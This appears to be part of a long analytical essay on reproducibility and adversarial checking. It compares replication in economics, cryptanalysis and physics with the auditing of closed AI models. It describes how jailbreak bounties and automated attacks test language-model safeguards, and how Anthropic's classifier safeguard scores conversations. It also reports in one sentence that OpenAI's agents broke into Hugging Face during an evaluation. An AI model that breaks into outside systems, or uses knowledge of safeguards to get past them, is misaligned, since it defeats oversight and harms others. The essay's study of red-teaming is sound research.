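Lorena Barba, an engineer who has long promoted open code, titled her reply *The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction*. Her 2016 essay, *The Hard Road to Reproducibility*, describes asking a new student to replicate her own group's simulations of the aerodynamics of flying snakes. She expected the job to be relatively straightforward because the data were available and the whole analysis was open. It took three years, four simulation programs and hundreds of runs. The group wanted to know whether other software would give the same answer, which is harder than rerunning the original code. But the group was checking its own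 work and had every file it needed, and the replication still took about as long as some of the cancer replications.

Juliana Freire, a computer scientist, asked in the title of her reply whether Donoho's model can scale beyond machine learning. *Human brain mapping at the singularity* takes up that question for brain research. Brain researchers now share a great deal of data and software, but they have few common challenges, partly because many of their questions have no agreed answer to score against. For example, researchers who trace nerve fibers from brain scans often compare their results with those of invasive methods, but these have limits too, so a mismatch doesn't show which result is wrong. The field's open-science events are collaborative, with hackathons before the annual meeting and awards for replication. Easier access to data and code accompanied more shared work in this field,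 and the article gives no sign that it led to a habit of refutation.

Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher, takes a view closer to Donoho's. In *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), he calls frictionless reproducibility the main driver of progress in machine learning. He endorses a commenter's view that readers don't need 90 pages of robustness checks when they can try the code and decide for themselves whether to accept it. He would require only that researchers adopt a stronger norm of openness in code, data and models.

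But Recht also thinks machine learning has little use for negative results. In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), he writes that the field advances "by demonstration alone". A successful paper shows that some method can predict something. He calls a paper invalid if it claims that something can't be predicted, because nobody can refute it in the field's terms and because sooner or later someone will change the rules slightly and predict it.

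If Recht is right, attacks on defenses have an advantage over other criticism because the attacker also has something to show, a picture that fools the model. A critic who says that a new method is no better than an old one can offer only a comparison, which the method's inventors can dispute by changing the settings.

### Economics and political science

Leading journals in economics and political science have made papers easier to check by requiring authors to post data and code, so these fields are a useful test. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a study led by the Institute for Replication, examined 110 articles published in 2022 and 2023 in 12 journals with this requirement. The share of papers in these journals with data and code files rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023.

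The institute recruited many of the checkers through one-day events called replication games. It put researchers from the same subfield into small teams and offered each team about five papers to choose from, three weeks in advance. The teams reran the original analysis and then tried reasonable alternatives, such as different control variables or a different sample. About 85% of the published results reproduced. Under the alternative analyses, 72% of the originally statistically significant estimates remained significant and in the same direction.

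The institute asked the teams why they had picked their papers. Teams could give more than one reason.

| Reason for choosing the paper | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| The methods it used | 45% |
| The journal that published it | 36% |
| How long the reproduction would take | 25% |
| None, because the institute assigned it | 13.6% |
| Statistical power, sample size and trust in the authors | 5% |
| A belief that the main results wouldn't hold up | 3.6% |

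A quarter of the teams considered how long the work would take, but only 3.6% reported suspicion as a factor. That figure may be too low, because the institute had told teams that the goal was not to prove papers wrong, and it warned against reporting only the analyses that made results disappear. Suspicious teams may not have wanted to admit it. If the instructions did discourage them, an organizer can make checking friendlier without changing how much work it takes.

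Friendly teams still found problems. Teams with more coding experience found lower robustness, even though they were less likely to choose a paper because they doubted it, so skill seems to have mattered more than hostility in exposing weak results.

A volunteer looking for papers to refute would also have gained little. Of the roughly 80 studies with significant results, only three (about 4%) lost all of them on reanalysis. Using the first section's invented values for the chance of acceptance (0.9) and the reward (ten weeks of work), the expected reward is 0.04 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.36 weeks, while the teams worked an average of 13 days, or 2.6 working weeks. An attack on a defense takes similar effort, which the first section assumed to be two weeks, but the attacker can expect to succeed most of the time. An easier standard for refutation, such as weakening one important estimate, would raise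 the volunteer's chance of success, but authors and readers would be less likely to treat the result as a refutation.

Low cost was therefore not enough to create a combative culture in these fields, though it probably led to more checking once someone organized the work. The sample can't be generalized to all of economics, because the institute favored papers with public data from journals that enforce their sharing rules.

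Making reproduction easier could even weaken scrutiny. Wonsil, Guerra and colleagues argue that when a reviewer can rerun a study by pushing a button, the reviewer no longer has to understand how the analysis works. An experiment can give the same number on every computer and still be opaque. eLife's *Rebooting reproducibility* is more hopeful, arguing that requiring reproducible work makes it easier for reviewers and peers to scrutinize it. Both can be true of different readers. SABRE's faulty test would have passed a push-button check, but having the code let a skilled reader find the fault.

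### Slow corrections inside machine learning

Other parts of machine learning share adversarial research's tools and many of its habits, so comparing it with them removes some of the differences between fields. In two of these areas, critics took years to find that much of the reported progress was doubtful.

Recommender systems predict which products, films or songs a person will like. Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural-network methods that leading conferences had published from 2015 to 2018. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They then compared these seven with older, simpler methods, which they tuned carefully. Simple methods, such as recommending whatever people with similar histories liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh did better than the simple methods, but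 it didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar pictures close together, so that a search for one bird finds others of its species. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim found that papers often compared a new method on a stronger network with an old method on a weaker one, or chose settings by looking at the test results. They retrained the methods on the same network and chose the settings without using the test pictures. WildML's *Replication Issues in AI research* quotes their conclusion that methods from 2006 and 2019 perform about the same. It also notes similar criticism in other subfields, especially deep reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error.

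Both subfields had long delays despite public code and data, so these aren't enough to produce a culture of breaking. But the checks also took more work and money than they appear to. Ferrari Dacrema and his colleagues couldn't get most of the methods to work, and a fair comparison requires retraining every method. Suppose a critic compares 15 methods and tries 50 settings for each, and every run takes two hours on a $2-an-hour processor. The 750 runs would cost $3,000, compared with about $1 for the 1,000-step attack priced earlier. A method's inventors can also object to the settings the critic chose.

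The results also refute less than a successful attack on a defense does. Such an attack shows that the defense fails at the one thing it was supposed to do. A recommender that loses to a well-tuned older method still works, and its inventors may have reported its accuracy correctly, but they were wrong about how much of an improvement it was.

### Cryptanalysis

Cryptographers design ciphers, and cryptanalysts try to break them. In 1883, long before anyone could download code, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the field's rule that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything except the key. Designers who follow this rule publish their ciphers and expect attacks.

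The US standards agency NIST turned this expectation into a contest when it looked for a new encryption standard. In 1998 it accepted 15 public designs, and researchers tried to break them. These researchers included rival designers, who had a reason to attack because each broken design meant one less competitor. Eli Biham, Bruce Schneier and others found an attack on MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the same conference where its designers presented it. NIST chose the winner, now called AES, in 2000.

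Cryptanalysts have also attacked ciphers that weren't public. The company behind the Mifare Classic, a chip card used for public transport, kept its cipher secret. In work published in 2008, Karsten Nohl and his colleagues ground down the chip layer by layer, photographed the circuits under a microscope and worked out the cipher from the pictures. This took far more work than downloading a model, and they did it without the designers' help.

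Some attacks were expensive to run. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that could try every key of DES, the old US encryption standard. The machine found a key in 56 hours. The group wanted to prove that DES keys were too short. Many cryptographers already believed this, so the reward was mostly political.

Cryptanalysts even give credit for attacks that nobody can run. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found a way to recover a 128-bit AES key in about 2^126.1 steps, instead of the 2^128 needed to try every key. This is about 3.7 times faster, but still far beyond the reach of any computer. Cryptanalysts considered it an important result because they count any method faster than trying every key as a theoretical break. Attacks on image defenses don't get this kind of credit, because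 the attacker has to produce the pictures.

An attack can take little computing to run but still be hard to find. SIKE, a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, grew out of a design from 2011 and stayed in another NIST competition for years. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke one version of it in about an hour on a single processor core, using mathematics that earlier attackers had overlooked. That hour is a poor measure of the effort behind the attack, because researchers had spent more than a decade looking for one.

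Low running costs and access to a working copy are therefore not necessary for a culture of breaking. A published cipher is free to study, and much of the work needs only paper and an ordinary computer, which probably lets more people try cryptanalysis. But the labor is highly skilled and often produces nothing, and the field rewards it anyway. In his *Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer* (1998), Schneier warned that anyone can design a cipher they can't break themselves, and advised readers to distrust designers who hadn't first shown that they could break other people's. Newcomers to cryptography earn credibility for their own designs by breaking existing ones, but machine learning researchers aren't expected to do this before publishing defenses.

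### LK-99

Physicists don't routinely replicate every new material, but they can act very fast when a claim is important enough. In July 2023 a team in South Korea reported that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Such a material could transform power lines and magnets. The recipe required common ingredients, a furnace and a few days, and laboratories and some amateurs around the world started making it almost immediately.

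By mid-August, replicators had largely settled the matter. Samples contained copper sulfide, whose resistance drops sharply at about 104 °C, close to the temperature at which the original team had seen a drop. A group at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart grew crystals without this impurity and found that they were insulators. The first failed attempts had met the usual objection that the replicators might have made the material badly. Finding the impurity answered that objection because it explained why some samples had looked promising.

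An earlier claim was harder to test. In 2020 a group led by Ranga Dias at the University of Rochester reported superconductivity near room temperature in a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen, but only at about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. Repeating the experiment requires squeezing a tiny sample between two diamonds, which few laboratories can do. Critics such as Jorge Hirsch and Dirk van der Marel instead challenged the published magnetic measurements. *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022, nearly two years after publishing it.

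Determined critics checked both claims, but the high cost in the Rochester case slowed them down and led them to examine the data rather than repeat the experiment. Two cases can't rule out other causes, such as how fully each team described its method, but the comparison fits the idea that low cost amplifies checking. Low cost isn't enough on its own, since plenty of less exciting materials are just as easy to make and nobody rushes to test them.

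### A few attackers

The habit of breaking defenses might also depend on a few people. *AutoAdvExBench* lists four large attack papers with 40 breaks between them. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote three of these papers, which account for 31 of the breaks. He also co-wrote four of the five works that the benchmark cites for its count of more than thirty broken defenses. He is the benchmark's first author and may know his own work best, so the list could overstate his share, though it is still large.

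This weakens the idea that a whole field acquired the habit. Most researchers who could have downloaded and attacked a defense didn't publish an attack, although the cost was low for them too. Those who did often came from computer security, where people learn to assume an opponent. Carlini and David Wagner are security researchers, and Carlini's self-study course in breaking defenses resembles one that Schneier wrote for ciphers. A security background could explain both why these researchers chose to attack and why they were good at it.

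Quick checking lets a handful of attackers test a noticeable part of a literature, even if it doesn't create more attackers. One person doing thirty cancer replications one after another, at the average of 197 weeks per paper, would need about 113 years. A skilled attacker can break thirty defenses in a few years and write other papers as well.

### When a break is no longer news

Researchers who attacked defenses did gain from the early papers. Athalye and colleagues won a best paper award in 2018 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also won one for their study of recommender systems, so conferences will honor criticism when it covers many papers at once.

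A single break now brings researchers much less credit, since it seldom counts as a contribution. Carlini and colleagues add that people generally consider image defenses much easier to break than traditional security systems. Breaks probably get little credit partly because reviewers tend not to be impressed by a few days' work, and partly because reviewers learn little from hearing that another defense failed if most new ones do. The argument that easier checking leads to more checking assumes that the credit stays the same as the effort falls. In practice, lower effort can also reduce the credit, and researchers may then check less than the effort alone would predict.

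The inequality from the first section shows how this favors large attack papers. Suppose an attack takes two weeks and a single break is worth two weeks of work to the attacker. With a 0.8 chance of success and a 0.9 chance of acceptance, the expected return is 1.44 weeks, less than the time spent. Now suppose a paper breaking at least five defenses is worth ten weeks. If ten defenses share a weakness, the attacker might spend two weeks on the first and half a week on each of the others, or 6.5 weeks in all. If the attempts succeed independently, the chance of at least five breaks is over 99%, and the expected return is about 8.9 weeks. In practice, a shared weakness tends to make the attempts succeed or fail together, but the batch is still the better choice.

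A defense with an unusual flaw fits badly into a large attack paper. Attacking it takes a new idea that may work on nothing else, so nobody has much reason to try, even if the computing costs a dollar. The four large attack papers appeared in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2022, so two years could pass before the next one. When a defense remains unbroken, readers therefore need to know whether anyone competent has attacked it.

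## What outsiders can no longer check when a model is closed

Re-attacks are cheap partly because defenders publish their code and weights, but many companies that build leading language models keep both private. Outsiders can reach these closed models only through a product, a paid interface or an agreement with the company. They can still make a closed model fail, but refuting a particular paper about it is much harder.

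### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access by what an auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and inner layers, compute gradients and retrain the model. Grey-box access falls between them. For example, the company might reveal the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.

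For someone planning a re-attack, the main arrangements are these:

| What the outsider gets | What still works | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the defense's code | Every step | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning through the company's interface | Retraining the model on new examples to see whether harmful abilities return | Exact gradients, a view of the inner layers, a copy to keep |
| Output probabilities | Estimating from many queries which changes bring the model closer to failing | The same, and retraining |
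| Text only | Writing prompts by hand, automated searches, trying attacks built on another model | The same, and a precise measure of how close an attempt came |
| Text behind filters | The same attacks, against the whole system | The same, and knowing which part stopped an attempt |
| An invitation | Whatever the agreement allows | A free choice of target and often the freedom to publish |

An invitation determines who may test, so an invited tester can have deeper access than the public.

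A defense can look much stronger when it is tested without gradients. Outsiders who could attack the image defense thermometer encoding only with pictures made on a different model would have measured 67% accuracy, while an attack using gradients reduced it to 30%.

Gradients matter less for language models than for image models, because an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel's color. Casper and colleagues concede that some query-only attacks are competitive, and that prompts written with human guidance are among the most effective. But gradient searches also find nonsensical-looking prompts that people would be unlikely to try. A tester without the weights would probably miss those failures, unless an attack built on an open model also worked on the closed one.

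Query-only access is least useful for checking a company's claim that its model has no failures. A tester can show that a failure exists by producing one, but nobody can try every prompt. Casper and colleagues argue that studying a model's internals can provide evidence that it doesn't have a particular failure, though they admit the methods are still imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Auditors can apply the same test to models with very different designs, and the company has less reason to worry about leaks. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor queries the same system as the public, and only until the company changes it.

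Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors more access without handing over the weights. A company could run an auditor's code on its own servers, or let the auditor develop tests on a mock model before running them on the real one. It could also have auditors work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Any of these could let the attacker use gradients again. But only people with the same access could rerun the attack, whereas anyone can check an attack on a model they can download.

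### Systems that change or disappear

Suppose a tester reports in March that 40 of 100 harmful requests get past a product's safeguards, but when someone else repeats the test in June, only five do. The first tester may have made a mistake, or the company may have retrained the model or adjusted a filter. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update closed models without reporting it, sometimes to block newly published attacks, so researchers can't tell whether a result still holds or which version produced it.

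This brings back the experimenters' regress. SABRE's developers also changed their system after Carlini's attack, but anyone who had downloaded the earlier version could still run the attack on it and confirm that it worked. With a closed model, only the company can rerun an attack on an earlier version, and only if it kept that version.

Some companies name their model versions, which lets outsiders retest a specific version until the company withdraws it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered money for a jailbreak that would get answers to five questions about biological dangers. It covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop and opened for applications on April 23. OpenAI later announced that testing would end on July 27, 95 days after applications opened, and that only GPT-5.6 would then be in scope. GPT-5.5 may have remained available after that date, but the program no longer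 covered attacks on it. Peer review alone took an average of 41 weeks in the cancer replication project, so at that pace a reviewer who wanted another test of GPT-5.5 would probably have asked after the program stopped covering it.

Once a company withdraws a closed model, no outsider can bring it back, whereas a patient programmer can usually repair old public code that has stopped working.

### Systems with hidden parts

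A product may combine a language model with several filters, and a user often can't tell which of them blocked a request. Suppose the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter catches half of the rest, so 5% get through. The same share gets through if the model refuses half and the filter catches 90% of the rest. An outsider who sees only that 95% of harmful requests fail can't test a claim that the filter catches 90% of what reaches it.

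Attackers have often relied on examining the parts of a defense separately. When Tramèr's team attacked a defense with many parts, for example, the code let them find the one scoring term that mattered. Against a closed product, they could still have searched for failures by trial and error, but they would have had much more trouble explaining why the defense failed or showing that its designers had tested it badly.

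### Permission to test

People who download a model can usually attack it without anyone's approval, but testing a closed model may violate the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven companies' policies and found that the terms for popular systems prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. The terms also let companies close an account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal.

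OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have reportedly suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator produced what he called visual plagiarism. Suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open another account.

It is unclear how much research these rules prevented. Longpre and colleagues learned about deterred researchers from informal conversations with people who do this work, so they missed anyone who had given up. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But they found that most outside testing was on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models. Researchers could run Llama on their own computers, so they did not need an account that a company could close.

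In the United States, companies might also sue testers under laws against unauthorized computer access and against bypassing technical protections. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to penalize their accounts and would restore any that it suspended by mistake. They argued that the company should not be the only judge of who acted in good faith. To avoid favoritism, they suggested letting universities and other trusted organizations approve researchers, much as the University of Michigan has done for access to Meta's social media data.

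Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after reading a draft. In March 2026 it opened a public bounty program for safety problems that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programs for other companies, launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. According to HackerOne, a company that adopts it shouldn't decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, and can't withdraw the protection afterward. But each program has to opt in, and the company still chooses which systems are open to testing.

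Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) is narrower. It promises not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, with Anthropic as the sole judge, and it excludes adversarial testing of models, though it invites people to report jailbreaks by email. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a separate program that gives accepted applicants free access to a guarded model for authorized attacks. Neither document promises legal protection to someone who tests the public product's safeguards without applying to the program.

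### A safeguard inside a product

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a safeguard that Anthropic built for Claude, its language model. The safeguard is meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the model writes an answer, a small and very cheap classifier called a linear probe reads the model's internal activity and scores the conversation. If the score is high enough, a second classifier, based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, judges the conversation as well. The system then combines the two:

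final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight target questions. Language models graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's.

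An outsider can verify very little of what the paper reports without Anthropic's help:

| Reported result | Where the figure comes from | What an outsider can check alone |
|---|---|---|
| The system flagged 0.05% of queries | A trial on real traffic from December 2025 | Nothing, because the conversations are private |
| The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier | The same trial | Nothing, because users can't see this step |
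| The system needed about 40 times less computing than an earlier version | Anthropic's measurements | Whether the published costs give this ratio |
| Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts | Anthropic's testing program | Whether the published rate matches the counts |
| Testing took about 1,736 hours | An estimate from usage logs | Nothing |
| No tester found a universal jailbreak | Private questions and grading | Whether the current product fails on other questions |
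| About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe | Some 7,000 stored conversations | Whether a similar probe works on an open model |
| Several classifiers were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations | A public collection of conversations | How often the whole product refuses them |

The published arithmetic is correct. The earlier version used 150 units of computing against 3.5 for the new one, a ratio of about 43, and one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is about 0.005 per thousand. The probe needs little computing because it adds up numbers that the model has already computed. Outsiders can check this too, and the paper illustrates the saving with the sizes of Gemma, a family of open-weight models.

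Outsiders can also question the paper's comparisons, as data sleuths do with published statistics. The paper compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for its first system, a drop of 87%. The team's own version of that older design is a closer comparison. It refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the new system refuses about a third less. Two intermediate versions refused less than the new system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The team measured these rates at different times, so small differences may not mean much.

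The vulnerability counts are also small. The older design had 13 in about 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. An intermediate version had two in 226,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would find one or none about 48% of the time, so the counts barely distinguish the new system from that version. These calculations assume that attempts succeed independently, which is doubtful when one person makes thousands of them. The testing programs also changed. Later testers had higher rewards and saw sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, and half of the target questions were new.

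To repeat the main test, an outsider would need the eight questions, the grading criteria, a fixed copy of the system and answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic has good reason not to publish some of these, since detailed answers about such weapons could be dangerous. It also let others test the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government testing institutes and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, for attacking various versions, but don't report what each found.

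The claim about universal jailbreaks is also hard to refute because it describes the result of a search. A report that testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours remains true even if another tester finds one the next day, whereas a claim that a released image classifier has 62% robust accuracy is false if any permitted attack pushes the figure lower. For one of the intermediate versions, the bounty program also produced no universal jailbreak that matched the detail of an unguarded model, but expert testers outside the program found universal jailbreaks after substantial effort.

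Anthropic's current bounty program can't settle the matter either. Its testers attack the classifiers that protect the company's latest and most advanced model. Any weakness they find is in that system, which may differ from the one that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025.

### Finding failures and refuting papers

Anyone can query a public product, so people still find and publish failures of closed models. Longpre and colleagues list many of these failures, including safeguards that worked poorly in less common languages and fine-tuning services that let customers undo a model's safety training. Using a product is also easier than running a released defense because there is nothing to install.

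Companies also pay for reports of some failures. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak and OpenAI up to $50,000. A public product can therefore have a low cost of access, a, and a high reward, R, in the first section's inequality. This may be enough to keep people attacking products, even if researchers rarely refute the papers about those products.

Closing a model reduces d, the chance that others accept the failure, more than any other term. In the earlier example with invented numbers, one confirmed break lowered the odds that a claim was true from 50 to 0.5. If outsiders can't rerun an attack on a closed model, and mistaken or misdescribed breaks therefore appear for 10% of true claims instead of 0.5%, the odds fall only from 50 to 10. A reader who trusted the claim before would still have reason to trust it.

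This may matter little to users. If a tester reports a jailbreak and the company blocks it within days, the product is safer, whether or not the report refutes a paper. Other researchers lose more, because they learn from explanations of why defenses break. Athalye and colleagues, for example, lowered the accuracy of several defenses and also identified a shared mistake that later researchers could look for in their own work.

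Companies can publish such lessons themselves. Cunningham and colleagues begin their paper by describing weaknesses in Anthropic's previous safeguard, then explain how they tried to fix them. This is more candid than most product announcements, but the company chooses which failures to describe, and outsiders cannot tell how many it left out.

### Open-weight stand-ins

Researchers who can't get access to a closed model can study an open-weight one instead. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. That delay may be acceptable for research that depends mainly on how capable a model is.

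The estimate concerns capabilities, though, and a stand-in lacks the closed product's filters and safety training. If an attack developed on an open model also works on the closed product, the tester has found a failure of the real system. But the product may still have the same weakness in a slightly different form even if the attack doesn't transfer.

Researchers could also rebuild a company's safeguard on an open model. Cunningham and colleagues describe how they trained their probe, including how many words or word pieces they averaged its score over. An outsider could train a similar probe, release it with all the code, and invite attacks. Anyone could then easily confirm a break, which would be evidence against the method. But Anthropic could reply that its training data were better or that its models behave differently. SABRE's developers made a similar argument when Carlini attacked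 a model he had trained himself.

Rebuilding a closed system's defense also takes time. At the ratio that Athalye's team reported, a critic who needs two weeks for the attack would need ten more to rebuild the defense. The expected return in the first section's invented example, 7.2 weeks, exceeds two weeks of effort but not twelve, so a volunteer who acted on these numbers would not take on the closed system's paper. If critics also have only a 60% chance of persuading others that a flaw in the copy exists in the original, the return falls to 4.3 weeks.

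Stand-ins are therefore more useful for testing general methods than for checking what a company reports about its product. Researchers can use them to test whether linear probes tend to miss certain conversations, for example, but not to verify whether Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of queries in December.

Even open weights can come with conditions. According to Longpre and colleagues, Meta's license for Llama 2 ended if someone used the model's outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property. But a company can't silently update a copy of the model on someone else's computer.

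### Models available by invitation

In 2026 some of the most capable models weren't available to the public, at least at first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices, reports that companies judged some new models too consequential to release without strong restrictions. One was Anthropic's Mythos, which could find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working attacks for them. According to the index, it found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, sometimes for less than $50 a run.

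The makers of the affected software can check whether each reported vulnerability is real without using Mythos. But they can't tell how often the model failed, how much people helped it or what a typical success cost. An invited tester might be able to measure these things, but other researchers would have to trust the tester or get their own invitation.

Access can also end for reasons that neither the company nor the tester controls. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, so anyone testing the model might have lost access in the middle of an experiment. The Future of Life Institute says that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

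Some skilled attackers now work for the companies. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote three of the four large attack papers on image defenses, and Javier Rando both list Anthropic as their employer. Employees may have access that outsiders lack and may well find more failures, but they can't independently check their own employer.

An invitation to test a closed model usually comes with a contract, much like the material transfer agreements that laboratories sign before sharing cells or plasmids. Both let the owner limit what the recipient does, and negotiating either can delay the work. But a laboratory that receives a plasmid can grow more of it and rerun an experiment years later, and one that can't get a plasmid may be able to remake it, as the cancer replicators did. Once access to a closed model ends, a tester has no copy to work with and can't build a replacement.

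The contracts can also restrict what testers say. Participants in Anthropic's bounty program may reveal that the program exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not disclose the test questions, details of the classifiers, or jailbreaks, including ones Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may publish the data they submit. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* says that OpenAI's program for biological risks also requires a nondisclosure agreement, and criticizes the lack of transparency about which reports OpenAI accepts.

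Secrecy is easier to justify for jailbreaks than for attacks on image defenses, because a working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons might cause harm if published, unlike an altered picture of a cat. But a company could keep the jailbreak and the questions secret and still let testers publish which version of the model they attacked, how long they spent and how many of the questions they got it to answer.

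## What frontier testing costs, and who can pay for it

Permission to test a model and the price of testing it are separate barriers. Some tests of a closed model would cost a few hundred dollars if the company allowed them, while others would cost millions even if the company shared every file. In the first section's inequality, a is the cost of access, which includes getting permission, and r is the cost of the test itself. For a leading language model, r can include queries, skilled labor, judging the answers and training new models.

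### Queries

In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported developing automated attacks on two deployed safeguards. One took 660,000 queries and cost $330, or about 0.05 cents per query. The other took 800,000 queries and cost $210, or about 0.03 cents per query. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, $330 would pay for just over three hours of an expert's time, so the researchers' labor probably cost far more than the queries.

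A university laboratory could easily afford $330, but it would have more trouble sending 660,000 queries. At one query a second, the test would take nearly eight days. If a company limited each customer to 1,000 queries a day, it would take almost two years, and the company might well replace the safeguard before then. A company that noticed the attack could also close the account under its terms of service. A bigger research budget wouldn't remove these obstacles, so money may be a smaller barrier to this kind of test than permission to send so many queries.

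### Falling prices and rising bills

Query prices are moving in two directions. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated what it cost to run three benchmarks, on science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs, between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it read and wrote by the lowest price on the market.

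The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. For software repairs, the estimate is so uncertain that the price may not have fallen at all. Over the same period, the cost of running the benchmarks on the best-scoring models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the bill rises tenfold.

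Suppose a test costs $1,000 on today's best model. If both trends continued, later tests would cost:

| Model tested | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| One with the same ability as today's best | $100–$200 | $10–$40 |
| The best one available by then | $3,000–$18,000 | $9,000–$324,000 |

The second row is much less certain, because the frontier samples have only five to seven data points per benchmark. The trends also come from benchmarks with a fixed set of questions, whereas an attacker may need a few queries or a million.

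Falling prices mostly help researchers who study older models or open-weight stand-ins. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models already offered the best value at low and middle prices. But testing the newest products is getting more expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The average cost of running the software benchmark stayed roughly constant, but a single run cost thousands of dollars for some models. Gundlach and colleagues left out newer benchmarks for agents, which they describe as becoming prohibitively expensive. By contrast, the agents that attacked image defenses in *AutoAdvExBench* cost less than $4 per defense.

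Gundlach and colleagues say that such bills have priced academics out of independent benchmarking and led to private firms that specialize in it, such as Artificial Analysis. These firms publish only some of what they learn.

### Human testers and bounties

Anthropic estimated that outsiders spent 1,736 hours attacking the safeguard described in the last section. At $100 an hour, that labor is worth about $174,000, more than 500 times the larger of the UK institute's two query bills. The comparison is rough because the institute attacked in a different way and may have had a different goal, but when people write the attacks themselves, their labor costs more than the queries.

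A bounty program shifts much of this expense to the testers. At $100 an hour, Anthropic's top reward of $35,000 would pay for 350 hours of work, but a tester with a 5% chance of winning it can expect only $1,750, enough for 17.5 hours. At the same odds, OpenAI's top reward of $50,000 would justify 25 hours. If nobody finds a universal jailbreak, the company gets the testing without paying the top reward.

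Bounties are therefore a cheap way to get many short attempts, but they give people little reason to try anything slow. Suppose an expert has an idea that would take 200 hours to try and has a 20% chance of working. The expected reward from Anthropic is $7,000, but the labor is worth $20,000. An expert on a salary could still afford to try it, because they are paid whether or not it works.

### Judging the answers

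Checking whether an attack fooled an image classifier costs almost nothing. But if an expert spent two minutes on each of 660,000 answers from a language model, the work would take 22,000 hours and cost $2.2 million.

Another language model can judge the answers for far less, but people still have to catch its mistakes. If it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless answers, an expert would have about 660 false alarms to review, which would take 22 hours and cost $2,200, nearly seven times as much as the queries. Harmful answers that the model missed are harder to find. If one in every 10,000 unflagged answers is harmful, an expert would have to read for about 333 hours, at a cost of $33,000, to expect to find one.

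Judging takes even longer when the model is an agent, because the tester has to follow a long series of actions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), even with this access they had too much material to read themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than people.

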